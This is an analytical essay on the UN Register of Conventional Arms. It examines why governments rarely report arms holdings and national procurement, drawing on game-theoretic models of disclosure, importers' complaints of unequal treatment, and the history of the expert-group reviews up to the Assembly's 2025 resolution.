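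Although a match rate of 40 per cent falls far short of verification, a mismatch gives other governments a specific question to ask, and a state that lies about a transfer risks contradiction by its partner. For example, Turkmenistan reported that it had exported 530 battle tanks, 543 armoured combat vehicles and 134 combat aircraft to Russia in 1996, but Russia reported receiving none of them. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had entered its own inventory on the wrong form. They could suspect this only because Russia should have reported the same weapons. A declaration of holdings can't be checked this way, because there is no partner to file a matching return.

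For a government with something to lose, the risk of declaring its holdings outweighs the benefit unless someone can verify them independently. The declaration may give away useful information if rivals believe it, and it reassures nobody if they don't. A neighbour with good satellites can check the number but learns little from it, while a neighbour without them would learn more but has to take it on trust. The problem is worse for low figures than for high ones, because a nervous neighbour wants to know the upper limit and a declaration alone cannot prove it. An army can show that it has at least 500 tanks by driving them past foreign military attachés, but it cannot show in the same way that it has no others in storage.

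Governments have some reason to tell the truth, since an intelligence service or a defector may later expose a false figure. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, then director of SIPRI, thought governments were unlikely to falsify published data, though he expected them to present it in ways that suited their policies. He also expected the major powers to keep relying on their own intelligence whatever the Register contained.

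### Enough openness to reassure, and enough to attack

Inspectors could establish the upper limit, but they would also see other things. Coe and Vaynman built a model around this problem to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In the basic version, one state might arm, and another might respond by attacking or by arming too. Arming and attacking are expensive, so both states would be better off with a deal in which the first holds back on arming and the second offers it better terms in their dispute. They show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

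The game runs over many periods. In each one, the second state either starts a conflict or makes an offer. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to break the deal by arming in secret. Secret arming costs *k* and succeeds within the period with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because the newly armed state wants to use its power to bargain. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Opening the country to monitoring raises τ. Cheating does not pay as long as:

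**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k**

S is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict and arming, so it is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating is detected, so the left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose. On the right, W is what the state could get from a conflict once newly armed, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed and the other side punished it. The difference between them, multiplied by the chance of success, is the gain from cheating, and *k* is the cost of cheating. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts payoffs that come a period later.

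A deal holds only if cheating is likely enough to be detected, which requires some minimum level of openness. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If openness had no other effect, states could always find a level that made a deal work, however great the temptation to cheat. But a state that lets inspectors in may also expose its weak points, which improves the other side's chances in a war. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep its promise. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. A deal that depends on monitoring is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

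It is harder to find a level of inspection that is both sufficient and acceptable when weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because checking them requires more intrusive inspection. It is also harder when a state keeps other secrets in the same places as the weapons, because it can then tolerate less inspection.

Iraq after 1991 had both problems. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on earlier work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear for Saddam Hussein's life and rule. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were large enough to conceal forbidden work, but a plotter could have used what they saw there. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and was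 supporting attempts to overthrow him. In this account, no level of inspection could have satisfied Washington without endangering the regime.

American and Soviet negotiators had more success with intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. This eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because inspectors could check for banned missiles while seeing little else.

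These cases show that officials took the danger seriously and that it shaped what they would accept, but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings, which they estimate account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Several of the failed negotiations also had other obstacles. France and Britain, for example, disagreed about how strong Germany should be.

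Coe and Vaynman's model covers voluntary reports as well as inspections, and they note that such reports may let a reader infer things the state did not mean to disclose. A return to the Register is about the mildest form of openness. Its seven totals create very little danger compared with a foreign officer walking through a depot. But they also do little to help anyone detect a secret build-up, because nobody checks them. The Register also sets no limits on weapons, so no state promises anything in return for another's figures. In the model, a state opens up to gain a share of S. Declaring holdings to the Register brings no such gain, so even a slight risk is enough to deter a state. This seems to me a better explanation of most blank forms than any great danger in the numbers.

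### What a rival can infer from silence

A well-known argument in economics holds that secrecy of this kind should collapse by itself. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981), independently developed it for sellers who know more than their customers. Sensible customers assume that whatever a seller withholds is unfavourable, so the seller with the best product has every reason to prove its quality. Customers then know that the silent sellers have something worse, so the second best discloses too, and then the third. In the end everyone discloses except perhaps the worst seller, whose quality customers can infer from its silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

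To illustrate the argument, suppose five states hold 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tanks. Their neighbours know these five numbers but not which state has which. Each state wants to look strong to deter an attack, and every declaration is truthful. If a state stays silent, its neighbours assume it has the average number of tanks held by the silent states. The last column covers the case where declaring does as much harm as looking 120 tanks weaker, perhaps because rivals can then plan against a known number.

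| Tanks held by the states still silent | Neighbours' estimate for each | Strongest silent state | Value to it of declaring, if free | Value if declaring costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 380 |
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 250 | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| 100, 200 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 80 |

When declaring has no drawback, the strongest silent state in every row gains by declaring, until only one state is silent and its neighbours know that it has 100 tanks. When declaring has a drawback equivalent to losing 120 tanks, the states with 500 and 400 tanks still declare, since they get 380 and 280 by declaring, against 300 and 250 by staying silent. The state with 300 stays silent, because it would get only 180 by declaring, against 200 by staying silent. The two weaker states stay silent too. Neighbours then estimate that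 each of these three states has 200 tanks, which is right for only one of them. If the drawback were above 200, even the strongest state would stay silent.

The Register looks much more like the case with costs, since SIPRI found holdings in only 12 of the 70 reports for 2022. But costs alone do not explain which states withhold their holdings. In the example the strongest states declare first, whereas Russia, China and India have some of the largest arsenals in the world and declare nothing. They may feel no need to prove their strength through a UN form, and they may also prefer to keep it hidden. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Branislav Slantchev and David Lindsey in which a state conceals its military strength, even at the risk of war, because revealing it would let the opponent prepare an effective response.

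A more basic difficulty is that states disagree about what counts as good news. Customers all want a better product, but 500 tanks may impress one neighbour and alarm another. Suppose the five states can prove their figures but want to look harmless instead of strong. They then declare in the opposite order, starting with the state that has 100 tanks, then the one with 200, until silence implies 500. A neighbour that doesn't know whether a silent state wants to look strong or harmless can't tell whether it has 100 tanks or 500. This is the problem in the blog post's full title, according to which non-disclosure is safest "When the Audience's Preferences are Uncertain".

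Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two further conditions, that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the silent party has the information. Most armies know how many tanks they have, but some governments have too few staff to submit a report, and a capable government that stays silent can be mistaken for one of them. The slides also describe the theory as one of verifiable disclosure, but a state that wants to look harmless cannot prove without inspectors that it has no more weapons than it declares.

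Senior American officials applied the economists' rule to Iraq anyway, taking Saddam's refusal to open every site as evidence that he had forbidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might also be protecting his regime. Iraq was in fact hiding the regime's vulnerability, and the officials' mistake contributed to the war of 2003.

Leaving the holdings form blank is far less suspicious than keeping inspectors out of a palace, as Iraq did. Iraq had a specific obligation to let inspectors in, and few other states were refusing them, whereas nearly every UN member leaves the form blank. If a hundred more states filled it in, neighbours would have better reason to be suspicious of those that still did not.

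## Why arms importers call the Register unfair

The Register can reveal more about states that import weapons than about states that make their own, because a seller may report a deal even if the buyer reports nothing. Some developing states made this objection in 1991, before the Assembly adopted the Register. They could later cite the founding resolution, which asked for a "universal and non-discriminatory" Register.

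In the Persian Gulf, for example, the Register shows Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) building up their arms, but not their rival Iran. The two monarchies buy mainly from the United States and western Europe, whose governments report at least part of what they sell. From 2010, UN sanctions barred Iran from importing any weapon in the Register's categories, so suppliers had nothing to report. Iran meanwhile built up its own arms industry, especially for missiles, and it publishes no details of what it makes.

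On paper, the rule is the same for everyone. The complaint is about its effect, which depends on where a state gets its weapons.

### Who makes the complaint

The United Nations expert group of 2016 discussed whether some governments did not take part because the Register was "inherently discriminatory". It also considered three other possible causes: the data had little bearing on some regions' security, the Register left out small arms, and some states had technical and bureaucratic difficulties. Elsewhere in its report, the group accepted the factual part of the complaint, that states buying from their own industry did not have to be as open about their acquisitions as states that depend on imports.

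The 2019 group was more guarded. It reported that some states perceive the Register as inherently discriminatory and that this may be one reason participation fell, according to Wezeman and colleagues' summary of paragraph 67 of its report (A/74/211). The summary does not name those states. The group could not agree on a remedy. Its 15 members included China, India, Russia, the United States and several other large producers, but no Arab state, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019).

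The Arab League has complained most persistently in public. In 1995 one delegation explained to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, why it had abstained on the annual resolution about the Register. According to the United Nations record, the speaker objected that Israel could produce and stockpile the most sophisticated weapons, and that outsiders saw only "the tip of the iceberg". The United Nations' *Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East* records that the League's members later expressed regret that the expert group of 2000 had not added holdings and national procurement to the Register. They also wanted it to cover weapons of mass destruction, particularly nuclear weapons.

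Libya restated the League's position in 2001, Syria in 2003 and Egypt in 2005. In 2003 the First Committee voted separately on one paragraph of the resolution. According to the United Nations' *Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Mideast*, 138 states voted to keep the paragraph, none voted against and 22 abstained. Eighteen of the 22 belonged to the Arab League, and the others were Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

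The League's complaint is therefore broader than the one the expert groups recorded. It combines the general grievance of arms-importing states with a specific one about Israel, which has an advanced arms industry and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

### Weapons that neither side reports

An importer can avoid much of this exposure by producing weapons under licence. Under the Register's guidance, neither the exporting nor the importing government has to report a kit as a transfer, and the weapon assembled from it belongs on the optional form for national procurement.

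India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI combat aircraft, the backbone of its air force, from Russia between 2002 and 2018. Wezeman and colleagues found that India had reported importing only 72 of them and Russia had reported exporting only 52. The two countries probably reported so few because Indian factories assembled or partly built most of the aircraft.

Both governments could have followed the guidance and still produced this result. Russia did not have to list an aircraft that it shipped in parts. India could treat the finished aircraft as its own production, which is reported on a form that India has never submitted. The two governments' figures also differ by 20, perhaps because they disagreed about when a partly assembled aircraft counts as complete.

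Pakistan has gradually moved from importing complete weapons to producing them under licence. The states that supply the technology and components generally don't report them, so suppliers' returns now cover less of what Pakistan acquires. Pakistan's own returns never included national procurement, and after 2015 it stopped reporting imports too. An aircraft that Pakistan assembles under licence will therefore probably not appear anywhere in the Register, though the seller may still report one that Pakistan buys complete.

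Between 2011 and 2017, the UAE assembled six corvettes, which are small warships, using components from several European states. None of those states had exported a complete warship, so they had no ship to report to the Register, and the UAE has never reported anything. Wezeman and colleagues could not find the ships in any state's report. If the UAE had bought the same ships complete from a European yard, the exporting government would have been expected to report them.

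The importers with the least arms industry have the most reason to complain. India, Pakistan and the UAE all depend heavily on foreign suppliers, but each has enough industry to keep some of its acquisitions out of the transfer data. A small state that orders a dozen finished armoured vehicles usually can't ask for a factory as part of the deal. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that many states are now turning to licensed production and technology transfer. As they do, the Register will increasingly expose the buyers that lack the industry to make such arrangements.

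Even a state that buys complete weapons is exposed only to the extent that its supplier reports the sales. Open sources confirm that Algeria received three Chinese frigates in 2015–16 and two Russian submarines in 2018, and that Sudan received six Chinese combat aircraft in 2017–18. Wezeman and colleagues found none of these in the sellers' reports, and neither buyer has ever reported. The United States, by contrast, reports most of its exports with a description of the weapon, so its customers have stronger grounds than Algeria to call the Register unfair.

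### Whether unfairness keeps importers away

The best evidence that unfairness drives importers away comes from the United Nations group's figures from 2016. The average number of states reporting imports each year fell from 42 in 2008–11 to 27 in 2012–15, while the number reporting exports held steady at about 31. The states that dropped out seem to have been those that buy weapons but don't sell them, as we would expect if importers thought the Register unfair.

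However, states with no transfers dropped out even faster. Nil reports fell from about 60 of the 113 reports for 2007 (53 per cent) to about 14 of the 54 for 2015 (26 per cent), accounting for roughly 46 of the 59 reports that disappeared. Unequal treatment is unlikely to explain why these governments stopped reporting, since they had no purchases for the Register to expose. Whatever made them stop, such as reporting fatigue or lack of interest, may also have made importers stop.

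The timing also weakens the complaint. The Assembly has treated imports and national procurement differently since 1991, and participation reached its highest level under that arrangement. Importers may have lost patience as successive reviews left the arrangement in place. But when the Assembly asked governments for their views on the Register's future, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied between 2013 and 2015. The request was partly about small arms, but an importer that felt unfairly treated could have used it to press for equal treatment.

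Most states that don't report also vote for the Register. The 2016 group counted 163 states that had supported the Assembly's resolution in 2011, 2013 or both. Of these, 69 sent no report between 2011 and 2015, although 61 of the 69 had reported in earlier years. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the resolution in 2011, 24 sent no report in that period. A government that considered the Register unjust could have abstained without penalty, so voting for it and then not reporting looks more like neglect than protest.

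The Arab League is different, because its members abstained and explained why. They repeated their objections for years, so the objections are hard to dismiss as an excuse. But objecting did not always stop a state from reporting. Lebanon and Qatar both abstained in 2003, and both sent information to the Register at some point between 2012 and 2015. Unfairness at the UN also cannot explain why Saudi Arabia and the UAE publish no overview at home of their arms purchases, which suggests that their governments prefer secrecy in general.

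The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, in force since 2002, avoids the Register's unequal treatment by requiring its parties to notify each other of major weapons they acquire, whether from abroad or from domestic producers. Even so, Wezeman and colleagues found no public record that any of the 17 parties had submitted a report on acquisitions since 2015. This is only a partial test of whether equal treatment keeps states reporting, because few of the parties have large arms industries and the Register's unequal treatment probably mattered less to them.

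The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover national production at all, so, like the Register, it exposes importers more than producers. Yet 62 governments reported their transfers under the treaty in 2018, compared with 43 for the Register. The treaty's parties have a legal duty to report, and states that dislike the terms need not join. Parties can also restrict their reports to other parties, and according to UNIDIR, 22 of the 63 governments that had reported on 2021 by late August 2022 had done so. Those 22 had compiled the figures and accepted the unequal rule, but were unwilling to make their reports public.

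An importer also gains little by refusing to report. All of the 20 largest arms exporters in 2012–21 have made information about their exports public, through the Register or the treaty, and SIPRI estimates that they account for 98 per cent of the volume of the trade. Their reports have gaps, as Algeria's ships show, but a buyer can't count on being left out, so silence doesn't reliably put it on an equal footing with producers. Refusing to report makes more sense as a protest, but it works as one only if other governments know the reason for it.

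Unfairness therefore seems to be a real grievance for many importers, but a minor cause of the decline in reporting. It probably matters more in the Arab League, along with the dispute over Israel's nuclear weapons and a habit of secrecy. UNIDIR's researchers, who advised the 2022 expert group, also doubt that changing the status of national procurement would raise participation much. They point out that many governments have weak procedures for collecting data on transfers, or none, and a fairer rule would not change that.

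### What equal treatment would require

A fairer rule might be worth having even if it didn't bring importers back. Wezeman and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on national procurement. If India and the UAE reported theirs, the missing Su-30MKIs and the six corvettes would appear in the Register. But governments would need a clear rule for kits. The Register's website shows imports and national procurement together, so if a seller reported a kit as an export and the buyer reported the finished aircraft as national procurement, a reader could count the aircraft twice.

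A harder problem is that reports of national procurement cover only new acquisitions, so a state that starts reporting now reveals nothing about what it built before. Suppose two rivals each had 200 combat aircraft at the start of 1992 and have added ten a year since, retiring none. One imports all its aircraft from sellers that report every sale, and the other builds its own. By the end of 2031, each will have added 400 aircraft and will hold 600. The table shows how many of each state's aircraft an outsider could find in the Register under different reporting practices.

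| What the Register contains at the end of 2031 | Importer's aircraft | Producer's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers only | 400 | 0 |
| Transfers, plus national procurement from 2027 | 400 | 50 |
| The same, but the producer leaves its form blank | 400 | 0 |
| Holdings declared by both | 600 | 600 |

If both states report national procurement, they are equally open about each new aircraft, but after five years of reporting the outsider sees 400 of the importer's aircraft and 50 of the producer's. The producer would have to release its figures back to 1992 to close that gap. A declaration of holdings closes it at once and also covers the 200 aircraft that each state had before the Register began.

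While reporting stays voluntary, changing the status of national procurement cannot remove the imbalance shown in the third row of the table. Even if the Assembly requested data on national procurement as firmly as it requests data on imports, a producer could ignore the request. An importer could ignore it too, but the states that sell to it would still report those sales.

Adding holdings would also hurt some importers more than it helped them. A poor importer with a small air force, for example, may not want to reveal how few aircraft it has left. The Arab League nevertheless asked for the Register to include both holdings and national procurement. Adding these would not have satisfied the League, because it also wanted nuclear weapons included.

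### The producers' reply

A producer can answer that the Register was built to deal with destabilising trade. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, governments wanted to notice the next build-up like Iraq's while they could still stop deliveries. A sale needs another government's agreement, so if five suppliers can see that they are all arming the same customer, each can withhold its next shipment. Other governments usually have no such leverage over a state that builds its own tanks. On this argument, importers are more exposed because other governments can restrict their purchases.

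Producers can add that they already report a great deal. Mariela Fogante of Argentina, who chaired the 2019 expert group, told the First Committee that large exporters supply most of the Register's information (United Nations, *First Committee 16th meeting*, 2019). She presented this as a weakness, because building confidence also requires importers to take part. An exporter's report also describes its customers' new weapons, so it does little to reassure a neighbour worried about the exporter's own army.

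Russia has defended the present scope more directly. In October 2025 its delegate called the Register a key means of identifying destabilising accumulations of weapons in different regions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). He was sceptical of attempts by "certain countries" to widen it, and recalled cases where others had used it for purposes outside its scope, such as defining arms embargoes. The 2016 group was told that the Security Council had used the Register's weapon categories for embargoes only twice. The worry about embargoes also has little to do with national procurement, which states could report without any change to the categories.

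The producers are right about why the Register began with trade, but the 1991 resolution set a wider objective, to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of arms, and the Register's aims include restraint in production as well as in transfers. A country's neighbours have as much to fear from 200 new tanks it builds as from 200 it imports. The argument about suppliers also fails for licensed production. Russia could have withheld the kits for the Su-30MKIs just as it could have withheld finished aircraft, so even a register meant only to restrain the arms trade should have counted them.

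## Why expert groups have not given stocks and transfers equal status

In 1991 the General Assembly presented the lower status of holdings and national procurement as temporary. Expert groups have reconsidered that status repeatedly, but none up to 2022 agreed to request either category on the same terms as imports and exports. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted firmer wording but still let each government decide whether to report them.

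The members of these groups are called governmental experts. Most are diplomats or defence officials, and they speak for their governments. The Secretary-General appoints them from a limited number of states, balanced by region. The 2003 group had members from 24 states.

### What the reviews changed

The table gives the main results of the reviews up to 2016, based mostly on summaries in the 2003 and 2016 UN reports.

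| Review | Main changes agreed | Holdings and national procurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Procedures for the first returns | Questions about what to count, left for later |
| 1994 | Little of substance | No agreement on expansion |
| 1997 | Later deadline, national contact points | Same status, but the UN would publish the figures |
| 2000 | Simplified nil form, regional workshops | No agreement on expansion |
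| 2003 | Artillery from 75 mm instead of 100 mm, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | No agreement on equal status |
| 2006 | Warships from 500 tonnes instead of 750, optional form for small arms | Still optional |
| 2009 | Revised forms, help for states that struggle to report | Still optional |
| 2013 | Guidance on reporting armed drones | Still optional |
| 2016 | Armed drones named in the combat aircraft category, trial of small-arms reporting | "Continue to invite" |

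The 1997 decision to publish these figures improved access to them. Until then, according to Chalmers and Greene, anyone who wanted the official copies had to consult a filing cabinet at UN headquarters in New York. But the decision changed only what the UN did with the figures it received, and a government could still ask it to keep them private.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan said on the Register's tenth anniversary that it could be "a more balanced instrument" if countries gave the same priority to all three kinds of data. The 2003 expert group discussed a proposal to put national procurement on the same basis as transfers, but its members disagreed. They cited security concerns and said it was unclear how the change would affect participation. The group "reaffirmed the goal of early expansion", which the Assembly had first set in 1991.

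The worry about participation was reasonable at the time, because the number of reports had just reached its peak. Officials from South-East Asia had met in Bali that February to discuss the Register, and most seemed to favour gradual progress that would not endanger its future. But keeping the two items optional did not prevent a sharp fall in participation later. Participation might have fallen further if the Assembly had asked for more, though there is no way to tell from the record.

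By 2016 the reformers had narrowed their aims. That year's United Nations expert group examined a proposal to request data on national procurement on the same basis as transfers. For holdings, it considered only whether an optional form would help. It recommended that the Secretary-General "continue to invite" states in a position to do so to provide data on both. The 2019 group did not agree on equal status either.

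### How one government can block a change

The groups adopt their reports by consensus, so any one member can block a recommendation. If each of 25 members independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 25 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time, although a majority would almost always be in favour. Real governments watch each other and trade concessions, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a proposal with wide support can fail at one review after another.

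Consensus also encourages members to link issues. A government that can block a popular change may offer to let it through in exchange for something it wants more. If several governments do this and their demands conflict, the popular change fails along with the demands.

The Assembly doesn't have to accept an expert group's recommendations. It adopts resolutions by vote, so a majority could at any time have asked states to report holdings on the same terms as transfers. In the autumn of 1997, after a disappointing review, Chalmers and Greene wondered whether anyone would try to strengthen the group's recommendations in the Assembly, which went on to endorse them.

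The likely reason for this restraint is that the Register is voluntary. If the Assembly had outvoted China and India on holdings, it could not have made them report any, and they might have stopped reporting their transfers as well. A large military power can always decline to send a return, so it would have kept its veto even under a different procedure. The Register's supporters therefore gain more from a text that such a power accepts than from a stronger one it ignores.

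The consensus rule also allows some change. Small arms such as rifles and light machine guns were outside the Register's seven categories, and in 2003 the group noted only that interested states could send information on their transfers. The 2006 group produced an optional form. The 2016 group agreed to a trial in which states would report small arms alongside the seven categories, and in 2022 the Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope accordingly.

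Adding small-arms transfers to the Register took 19 years, and members of the expert groups raised some of the same objections they had raised to other expansions. In 2016 some worried that the extra work would discourage states from reporting, and the group discussed whether security concerns might lead some governments to withhold their small-arms data. The proposal still moved forward, partly because of steady pressure from African and Latin American states for which small arms are a more immediate threat than tanks. It covered only transfers, so governments did not have to report how many rifles their armies owned or how many their own factories had made for them, which may be why the large producers could accept it.

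### Who resisted

The official reports rarely attribute a position to a state. The 2003 report mentions only "different viewpoints existing within the Group". Chalmers and Greene name China, India and Israel among the holdouts in the 1990s and describe Russia and Pakistan as also doubtful.

The membership lists help narrow this down for later reviews. All five of those countries had experts in the 2003 group, so any of them could have blocked equal status. In 2016, China and Russia were members but India, Israel and Pakistan were not, and the proposal for national procurement failed again, so opposition from India or Israel cannot be the whole explanation. The lists do not show whether China, Russia or another member objected in 2016. Members may also have held back because they feared that states outside the group would stop reporting.

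China, India, Israel and Russia all have large arms industries and, at least in the 1990s, all reported their transfers. Equal status would have meant asking each of them for data it had been free to withhold. Their security reasons vary in strength, but the expert groups decide by consensus, so a government can block a change without persuading the others that its reasons are good.

### Egypt's demand to include nuclear weapons

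The 1997 group nearly reached a useful agreement on a different question, which weapons the Register should count. According to Chalmers and Greene, who helped to organise a workshop for its members in Tokyo that May, the group seemed early on as if it might lower the thresholds for three categories. Artillery would have counted from 75 millimetres instead of 100, warships from 400 tonnes instead of 750, and missiles from a range of 10 kilometres instead of 25. Most members also wanted to count missiles separately from their launchers.

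Egypt refused to agree unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction. Most members opposed this. Some rejected the idea of a nuclear register in principle, and others feared that disputes about nuclear weapons would hold up work on the existing Register. South Africa and several other states then said they would agree only if light weapons were included. Governments that doubted anyone could track rifle transfers would not accept this. The group adopted none of the proposed changes to the categories.

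Egypt had reported to the Register only in its first year. Some members were apparently willing to give up the new thresholds if that would encourage Egypt to return, but Chalmers and Greene doubted it would work. They thought nuclear weapons should have their own register, an idea that Germany and Argentina had raised in 1993 and 1994. Each nuclear-armed state could begin by declaring its total number of warheads.

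In 2000 the expert group again heard proposals for openness about nuclear weapons, the bombers and other systems that deliver them, weapons-grade material and the plants that produce it. The group agreed that the Register covered only conventional arms and left the question to the Assembly. This settled the issue within the expert groups, but Arab League members continued to abstain.

The 2003 review suggests that the nuclear dispute was not what prevented equal status for holdings and national procurement. No Arab state had an expert in that group, and its members agreed to lower the artillery threshold to 75 millimetres, a change that had failed in 1997, but they still could not agree on equal status. The groups of 2016 and 2019 had no Arab members either, and they also failed to agree on it. The Arab League wanted holdings and national procurement included, as long as nuclear weapons were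 too. Its demand delayed changes to the categories, but the resistance to declaring stocks and production came from elsewhere.

### China's protest over Taiwan

China stopped reporting in 1998 because the United States had begun to list its arms exports to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its own territory, and not because of the Register's optional data. In 1997 China objected that these exports were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the UN to delete such entries from future reports. The next American return still included a footnote listing 30 battle tanks, 60 F-16 combat aircraft, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles delivered to Taiwan in 1997. The UN published the return with a statement that it took no position on the legal status of any territory. China sent no return for that year and made clear that this was deliberate.

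Chalmers and Greene point out that China was protesting about another government's return, not about what China itself was asked to disclose. A reader who saw only the missing return might have mistaken the protest for secrecy. Other blank entries in the Register could be misread in the same way, since a state may stay silent to make a point about sovereignty or recognition unrelated to its weapons.

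Other suppliers had avoided the problem by leaving Taiwan out. SIPRI estimated that France delivered 24 Mirage combat aircraft, their missiles and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, and that these made up 62 per cent of French arms exports that year. France left them all out of its return and faced no similar protest.

Chalmers and Greene thought there was a strong case for reporting arms deliveries to Taiwan, because a war over the island was one of the likelier conflicts in the world. Taiwan was also the largest arms importer of 1997, by SIPRI's figures. Yet they advised the United States and France to leave Taiwan out of their UN returns if China would not participate otherwise, and to publish the figures through their own parliaments or other channels. SIPRI estimated that China accounted for less than 1 per cent of world arms exports that year, so the Register would have lost far more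 data than it gained.

They were willing to accept this because of China's political weight as a permanent member of the Security Council. They feared that a long Chinese absence would damage the Register's legitimacy and give other reluctant governments an excuse to withdraw. Iran, which bought many of its weapons from China, had also sent nothing by March 1999. Iran was often late, but Chalmers and Greene thought that if it stopped reporting in the same year as China, few people would see this as a coincidence.

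China later resumed reporting, but the episode helps explain why supporters of equal status did not insist on it. Two of the Register's closest observers were willing to give up data on the world's largest importer to keep China in the Register, so diplomats were unlikely to risk losing China over a request for data on holdings that it would probably ignore.

### National procurement first, holdings later

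Since full expansion looked out of reach, Chalmers and Greene suggested a compromise for the 2000 review. The Register would cover national procurement on the same basis as transfers, and a future review would deal with holdings. This compromise would answer the importers' complaint of unfair treatment, at least for new weapons. Figures for a single year's purchases also reveal less than totals for the whole force, and many governments already publish part of them in their budgets. The UN would not need a new concept, because national procurement and imports are both ways of acquiring weapons.

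The states most likely to object, however, are those that make their own weapons. National procurement is the main information that a country such as Israel or China is not already asked to report to the Register each year, and it shows which forces the government is strengthening now. States that import nearly all their weapons would lose almost nothing by agreeing, but they were not the ones blocking agreement.

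Reporting practice also gives little support to the idea that governments find national procurement easier to disclose than holdings. The 2016 UN expert group counted 54 states that had declared holdings at least once since the Register began, and 48 that had declared national procurement. The average number of states reporting national procurement fell from 21 a year in 2008–11 to 10 a year in 2012–15, while the number declaring holdings hardly changed and was 25 for both 2013 and 2015. The lack of an arms industry in some states cannot explain why the number reporting procurement halved within a few years.

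The 2003 and 2016 groups both considered giving national procurement equal status with transfers, but neither could agree on it. So leaving holdings for later did not win over whoever objected. The same approach might still have been worth trying in 2000, before reporting declined, but the later reviews suggest it would have failed then too.

States would also have had little reason to trust a promise to deal with holdings later, since each review had already postponed expansion to the next. Once national procurement had equal status, importers would have had less reason to keep pressing for holdings, and any further change would again have needed every member's consent. States that mainly want to know the size of a neighbour's army might therefore have done better to seek both together, or to ask for holdings in a form reluctant governments could accept, such as totals exchanged in private.

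### From "invites" to "calls upon"

The reforms that succeeded were small and practical. In 2003 members first discussed offering states an illustrative form for reporting national procurement, but the group did not recommend one. By 2016 the Register's online reporting tool contained forms for both national procurement and holdings, which the group called "de facto" forms. The group wanted states to be able to use them offline in all six official UN languages. The 2022 group supplied reference forms for both items.

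The UN General Assembly endorsed that group's report in resolution 77/69, *Transparency in armaments* (2022). The resolution invited states "in a position to do so" to provide information on national procurement and holdings, using the reference form "or any other method they deem appropriate". It was much firmer on transfers, calling upon member states to send the data by 31 May each year, "with a view to achieving universal participation".

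The 2022 text was weaker than the original in one respect. The original invitation applied "pending the expansion of the Register", while the 2022 invitation applied "pending further development of the Register", which could refer to almost any change. Resolution 74/53 of 2019 had also only invited states to report.

The new forms do not seem to have led many governments to report. Fewer states declared holdings or national procurement for 2023, the first full year after the resolution, than for 2018. A form helps officials who are allowed to release the figures but do not know how to present them, and few governments seem to have had that problem.

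In the same resolution, the Assembly asked for another expert group and told it to examine how participation in the Register relates to the Register's scope and use. According to UNODA, the group was scheduled to meet for a week each in New York in December 2024, Geneva in February 2025 and New York in May 2025. Its report went to the Assembly as document A/80/121.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/28 by 150 votes to none, with 25 abstentions. The Assembly now "calls upon" states in a position to do so to voluntarily provide information on both national procurement and holdings. The table compares the wording since 1991.

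| Resolution | Verb for holdings and national procurement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 46/36 L (1991) | "invites" | "available" information, pending expansion |
| 74/53 (2019) | "invites" | Still background information |
| 77/69 (2022) | "invites" | States in a position to do so, pending further development |
| 80/28 (2025) | "calls upon" | States in a position to do so, voluntarily |

The change of verb matters somewhat. The Assembly now "calls upon" states to report their holdings, as it has for transfers since 1991, so a government can no longer say that it has merely been invited to do so. An official who wants to publish holdings can cite the new wording when asking the defence ministry for the figures. The Assembly also applied the verb to holdings and national procurement at the same time, rather than to procurement first.

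The qualifications let each government decide whether it is in a position to report, so a government that considers its tank total a military secret can decide that it is not. The word "voluntarily" has no legal effect, because reporting transfers is voluntary too. But by repeating it for holdings and national procurement, the Assembly signals politically that it expects less of states here than it does for imports and exports. In 2022 it put neither qualification on its request for data on transfers. Holdings and national procurement are now treated more like small arms, on which the 2022 resolution also requested information only from states in a position to provide it.

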